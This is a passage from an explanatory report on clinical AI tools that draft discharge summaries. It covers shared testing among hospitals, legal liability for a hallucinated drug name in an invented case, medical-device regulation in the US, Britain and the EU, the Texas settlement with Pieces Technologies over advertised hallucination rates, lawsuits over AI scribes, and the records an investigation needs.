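One proposal is to match the work to the risk and use existing committees. At Bryan Health System, a small group decides which proposed tools need a full review, and the clinical, security, legal, quality and data teams each have a 12-question assessment. CHAI (2026) quotes an IT director for community health centres in South Carolina who considers CHAI's free playbooks suitable for centres with limited staff. The playbooks could save a small hospital from writing its own policies, but staff would still need time to check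 summaries.

Sharing the testing between hospitals would help more. If ten hospitals used the same configuration and each spent about 50 hours reviewing 300 summaries, together they would have 3,000 reviewed summaries. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that combines results from certain AI tools across many organisations. WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals serving mainly rural and small communities, develops tools jointly with partners, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Suppliers could also do some of the monitoring, but they have a commercial interest in good results, so the hospital should be able to see the cases behind those results.

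Shared testing would not detect a local fault, such as one hospital's pharmacy notes never reaching the model. Each hospital would still have to check its own connections, review some high-risk summaries and name someone with the authority to turn the tool off. A hospital that cannot do this could limit the tool to lower-risk patients or wait until a partner can help.

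## Who is accountable for an error

Suppose the invented 82-year-old goes home on the right treatment, 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day, but the model's draft of her discharge summary lists "rivaroxaban 2.5 mg twice a day". Rivaroxaban is another blood thinner. Doctors prescribe that dose to some patients with narrowed arteries, but it is too low to prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation. A hospital doctor signs the summary, her family doctor changes the prescription to match, and two months later she has a stroke.

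Real tools make similar mistakes. Stanciuc describes an NHS case, collected by Healthwatch England, in which an AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one.

Responsibility for the stroke could fall on any of four parties.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who signed | The final text | The right drug, from the patient's record | Duty of care to the patient, professional rules |
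| Hospital | Choice of tool, training, time allowed for checking | How often its signed summaries contained errors, if it sampled them | Duty of care to the patient, safety standards |
| Record supplier | The prompt, the notes that reached the model, on-screen warnings | Similar errors at other hospitals | Contract with the hospital, advertising and product law |
| Model developer | The model's training, updates and retirement | How often the model makes such errors in general | Usually a contract with the supplier; product law in some countries |

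The hospital doctor was best placed to notice the wrong drug in this summary, and the supplier to notice that its tool was confusing the same two drugs at several hospitals. The family doctor could also have asked why the hospital had changed the patient's blood thinner, and may share the blame.

### Negligence and the signature

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the expected standard, and harmed her as a result. The hospital doctor clearly owed her a duty. The standard is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same position, which is less than perfection.

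A doctor who misses a wrong drug name looks careless when the right one is on the prescription chart. The doctor's lawyers could argue that doctors in the patient-message experiment missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so a careful doctor might have missed this one too. That defence could fail, because a court can decide that a common practice is unsafe.

Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness, because some patients have strokes even on the right drug. A rough estimate is

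probability that the error caused the stroke = 1 − (risk on the right drug ÷ risk on the wrong drug).

If her risk over the period was 2% on the right drug and 5% on the wrong one, the probability is 60%. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so she could win. If the wrong drug still gave some protection and her risk was only 3%, the probability falls to 33%, and she could lose even though the summary was plainly wrong. These risks are invented, and a court would also consider evidence specific to her.

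The doctor's signature is strong evidence that the doctor accepted responsibility for the text, but it does not show whether the hospital allowed enough time to check the text or whether the supplier had ignored earlier reports of the same mistake. More than one party's negligence can cause the same injury.

In England, a patient would normally claim against the NHS trust that employs the doctor. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls liability for AI tools "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. It warns that a trust or family practice may have a non-delegable duty, which it cannot pass to a contractor. If nobody can establish which party is liable, or the supplier has too little insurance, the claim may fall on the trust. The trust can still sue the supplier.

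### Discipline, disclosure and correction

A negligence claim seeks compensation for harm. Professional discipline is a separate process in which the General Medical Council in Britain, or a state medical board in the United States, decides whether a doctor is fit to practise. One honest mistake usually does not end a career, but a doctor who routinely signed drafts unread, or who altered the record after the stroke, could face discipline even if no patient won compensation.

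The duty to tell the patient applies even when no one is at fault. In England, the law requires healthcare organisations to tell patients about unexpected incidents that cause at least moderate harm, apologise, and follow up in writing. Doctors also have a professional duty to be open, and an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. In the United States, the rules vary by state.

A useful explanation to the patient would include three facts: the summary named the wrong drug, software drafted it, and the doctor missed the error. If a pharmacist had caught the mistake before she took a tablet, the legal duty might not apply, but she would still need to know which drug to take.

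The hospital also has to correct the record. Patients in Britain and the EU have a right to get inaccurate personal data corrected, and US patients can ask for an amendment. The family doctor and the pharmacy already have the wrong version, so someone should contact both directly. The hospital should keep the original for investigators but mark it clearly as wrong. Otherwise, a model drafting the patient's next discharge summary could copy the error from it.

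Staff should report the incident too. Under NHS England's guidance, reports go through the hospital's own system to a national safety database. If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer must also report serious incidents to the regulator.

### When software becomes a medical device

A product's status as a medical device determines which checks it must pass before sale and what its maker must do afterwards. In both the United States and Britain, that status depends heavily on what the maker intends the product to do.

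FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the US Food and Drug Administration's current, non-binding interpretation of the law. Decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
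- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include a tool that gathers care instructions, medication needs and follow-up plans to help a professional assemble discharge papers. This is close to drafting a discharge note, though a language model that writes the whole narrative does more. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidance does not address the wider range of documentation tools now entering clinics.

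A tool that gives a single directive, such as halving a patient's apixaban dose, would normally count as a medical device. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) objects that the agency left "clinically appropriate" undefined, which leaves developers to decide when a single recommendation is justified.

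Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device, because a hurried user cannot review the reasons for a recommendation. For example, software that detects a possible stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, according to FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals is also a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

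In Britain, the main document is *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published on 29 July 2026. It covers AI scribes and related tools. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The MHRA gives an example of a tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to review. This tool is not a medical device, provided its maker does not intend it to add new information that would affect clinical decisions.

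The wrong drug in the invented summary would not change that. Under the guidance, a hallucination does not by itself give a product a new purpose. However, the MHRA expects makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose.

Marketing can change a product's status even when the software stays the same. A scribe that only summarises conversations becomes a device if its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A general disclaimer does not cancel such a claim. Adding a feature that suggests diagnoses or treatments also makes a scribe a device, so the maker has to reconsider the product's status with every change.

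The table applies these rules to the uses in question. The entries marked "probably" are inferences from the guidance.

| Use | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge draft that restates the record for a doctor to check | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| Summary of a trial for doctors in general | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| List of treatment options for this patient, with reasons, for a doctor | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Probably a device |
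| Treatment advice given directly to this patient | A device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules | Probably a device |

A trial-summary tool resembles the MHRA's example of software that reproduces a medical text for reference. If the tool also matched the trial to a patient's record, it could still fall outside the US device rules, because the FDA lists matching patients to published studies among its non-device examples. In Britain, its status as a device would depend on whether it also suggested a treatment.

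In Britain, medical devices in class IIa or above need certification from an outside body. Tools that are not devices must still meet the NHS's digital safety standards. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. A listing is therefore weak evidence that a product makes few errors.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and also covers Northern Ireland, so a supplier selling across the UK has to consider two sets of rules. Under the EU rules, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher. There is a good case that software whose drafts only restate the record falls outside the regulation.

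The EU's AI Act adds requirements such as risk management, automatic logs and human oversight for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. The version adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals should confirm the date in force before signing a contract.

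### The Pieces settlement

A company can also break the law by how it advertises its error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells tools that summarise patients' care and draft progress notes. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products.

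The Texas Attorney General alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. The case relied on the state's consumer protection law and did not involve an injured patient. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, and the two sides settled in 2024 without a financial penalty.

Under the settlement terms described in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must either explain what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and must give customers documentation of known risks and the information they need to monitor for errors. According to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024), the obligations run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state. Pieces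 can ask to end them after a year.

Nobody publicly established the true rate, but a rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to exclude a rate above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours.

Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it selected summaries at random, had a second AI flag possible severe hallucinations, and sent the flagged summaries to a physician. This saves a lot of work, but the physician never sees an error that the second AI misses.

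The meaning of an error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per summary or per sentence. At a hospital that issues 50,000 summaries a year, one severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean one every two years. One per 100,000 sentences, with 40 sentences in each summary, would mean 20 a year. Pieces argued that the industry had no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. That is a fair complaint, but the lack of a standard is also a reason for a company to publish its definitions with its numbers.

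### Lawsuits over AI scribes

By early September 2026, Healthcare Dive had reported that it found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer quoted in the article, cautions that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such cases take a long time to become public. Some may also settle privately. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the tools are safe, and hospitals have no ruling to guide them.

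Patients have sued over being recorded rather than over errors. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a proposed class action filed in San Diego in late November 2025. The patient alleges that a clinic recorded his appointment without his consent, which he discovered by reading his notes. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar suit in Pennsylvania.

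An Ohio class action alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let a supplier take recordings of patient conversations to improve the supplier's products, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. Eleven US states require everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording, according to *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* in Becker's Hospital Review.

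These lawsuits have little bearing on a tool that drafts discharge summaries from written notes, because it doesn't record anyone. The Ohio allegation is an exception, since a supplier could also reuse written records to improve its product. A hospital's contract should state whether the supplier may do so.

### Should the doctor who signs be responsible?

Current official guidance largely holds clinicians accountable. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA to hospital leaders, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving a tool's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. The experts in Healthcare Dive's article also expect clinicians to answer for errors in notes they sign, whether or not they used AI.

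The doctor who signs a summary should be responsible for its errors because the doctor has the record, may know the patient, and has the last chance to stop a mistake. Doctors already answer for summaries they sign after a junior colleague drafts them. If responsibility were unclear, the doctor might assume the software had checked a drug, while the supplier assumed the doctor would check it.

The main objection is that this blames people for errors without giving them the means to detect them. A doctor cannot inspect the model or see how often it confuses two drugs. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the MHRA's guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint that predates the guidance, found that UK clinicians lacked support even to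 verify a scribe's regulatory status.

The comparison with a junior colleague is also imperfect. A senior doctor can learn which colleagues are careful and ask them what they meant, but a model writes correct and incorrect statements equally fluently. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns in Healthcare Dive's article that doctors may review notes less carefully as they come to rely on a scribe. KevinMD argues that "influence is harder to regulate than responsibility". Holding doctors responsible gives them a reason to check, but it doesn't make plausible errors easier to spot.

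Suppliers may also be able to prevent some errors with less work than doctors can. If doctors spent two more minutes checking the drug names in each summary, a hospital that issued 50,000 summaries a year would use about 1,670 extra hours. A supplier could instead build one automatic check against the prescribing system and install it at every hospital. Doctors would still have to look for errors that the software could not catch, but a rule that holds only doctors responsible gives the supplier too little reason to build the check.

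One proposal is to regulate more of these tools as medical devices. In a statement on its website, the Royal College of Physicians objects that the burden now falls on individual clinicians and trusts instead of being shared within a regulated framework. It adds that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them. Device rules would require more evidence from suppliers, but certification takes time and money, and someone would still have to check each draft.

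Contracts can divide the cost of an error without new legislation, but their terms can leave the hospital paying more than its share. Suppose a court awards the patient £500,000 and finds the supplier responsible for 60% of it, or £300,000. If the contract caps what the hospital can recover from the supplier at £100,000, the hospital could end up paying the other £400,000. NHS England advises trusts to involve their lawyers before buying a tool, and to consider how customising it, for example with their own templates, could affect liability.

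A third approach is to make suppliers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. A new EU directive explicitly applies this rule to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer that supplies a defective model as a component may also be liable. It remains unclear how courts will decide whether one wrong sentence makes a product defective, given that language models are known to make mistakes.

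The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party could control. A doctor should answer for an error that a careful check in the available time would have revealed, and the hospital for allowing too little time. A supplier that knew of a recurring fault and did not fix it or warn its customers should bear much of the responsibility, even when a doctor signed. This would not excuse the doctor in the invented case if the right drug was easy to find, but the investigation would also have to examine what the hospital and the supplier did.

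### Records an investigation needs

NHS England advises hospitals to design AI processes so that investigators can trace what happened. For the wrong drug, they would need the following.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The draft exactly as the model wrote it | Did the wrong drug come from the model or a person? |
| The notes and prescriptions the model received | Did they include the right drug? |
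| Model version, settings and prompt | Did a recent change cause the error? |
| Each edit, with its author and time | Did the doctor change the medication section? |
| Warnings shown and dismissed | Did the software flag the mismatch? |
| The signed version and where it went | Who else needs a correction? |
| Earlier error reports and audits | Did the hospital or supplier already know of the fault? |

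The answers could change who is responsible. If the draft named apixaban and the doctor replaced it, the model did not cause the error. If the supplier switched models a week earlier without telling the hospital and similar errors then became more common, the supplier may bear more responsibility. If the hospital had turned off a warning because staff found it annoying, investigators should ask who approved this and what they knew about the risk.

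Some logs need careful interpretation. A log might show that the doctor had the draft open for only 20 seconds, which can suggest a careless review, but the doctor may have just read the patient's whole record in another window.

Investigators can't recover a lost draft by running the model again, because the output may differ and the developer may have retired that version. The hospital therefore has to save the original output when the model produces it and keep it long enough for a later claim. In England, a patient usually has three years to start a claim, from the injury or from when she learned of its likely cause. A supplier that deletes drafts after 30 days could erase the best evidence before anyone asks for it.

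Storing every draft gives hackers another copy of private information to steal, and may reveal mistakes that a hospital would prefer not to disclose. The added privacy risk is modest for discharge drafts, because most of their content is already in the patient's record, but audio of a consultation is more sensitive.

Patients may not be able to see all of this material. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington state judge treated exam-room audio as similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. If other courts treated unsigned drafts the same way, a patient who requested her records could receive the signed summary but not the draft that would show where the wrong drug came from.

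Hospitals can also have trouble getting evidence, because the supplier may hold the prompts and model logs. In a joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers' compliance and manage changes throughout the contract, including when the AI model is updated. The contract should also require the supplier to preserve its logs as soon as the hospital reports a serious error.
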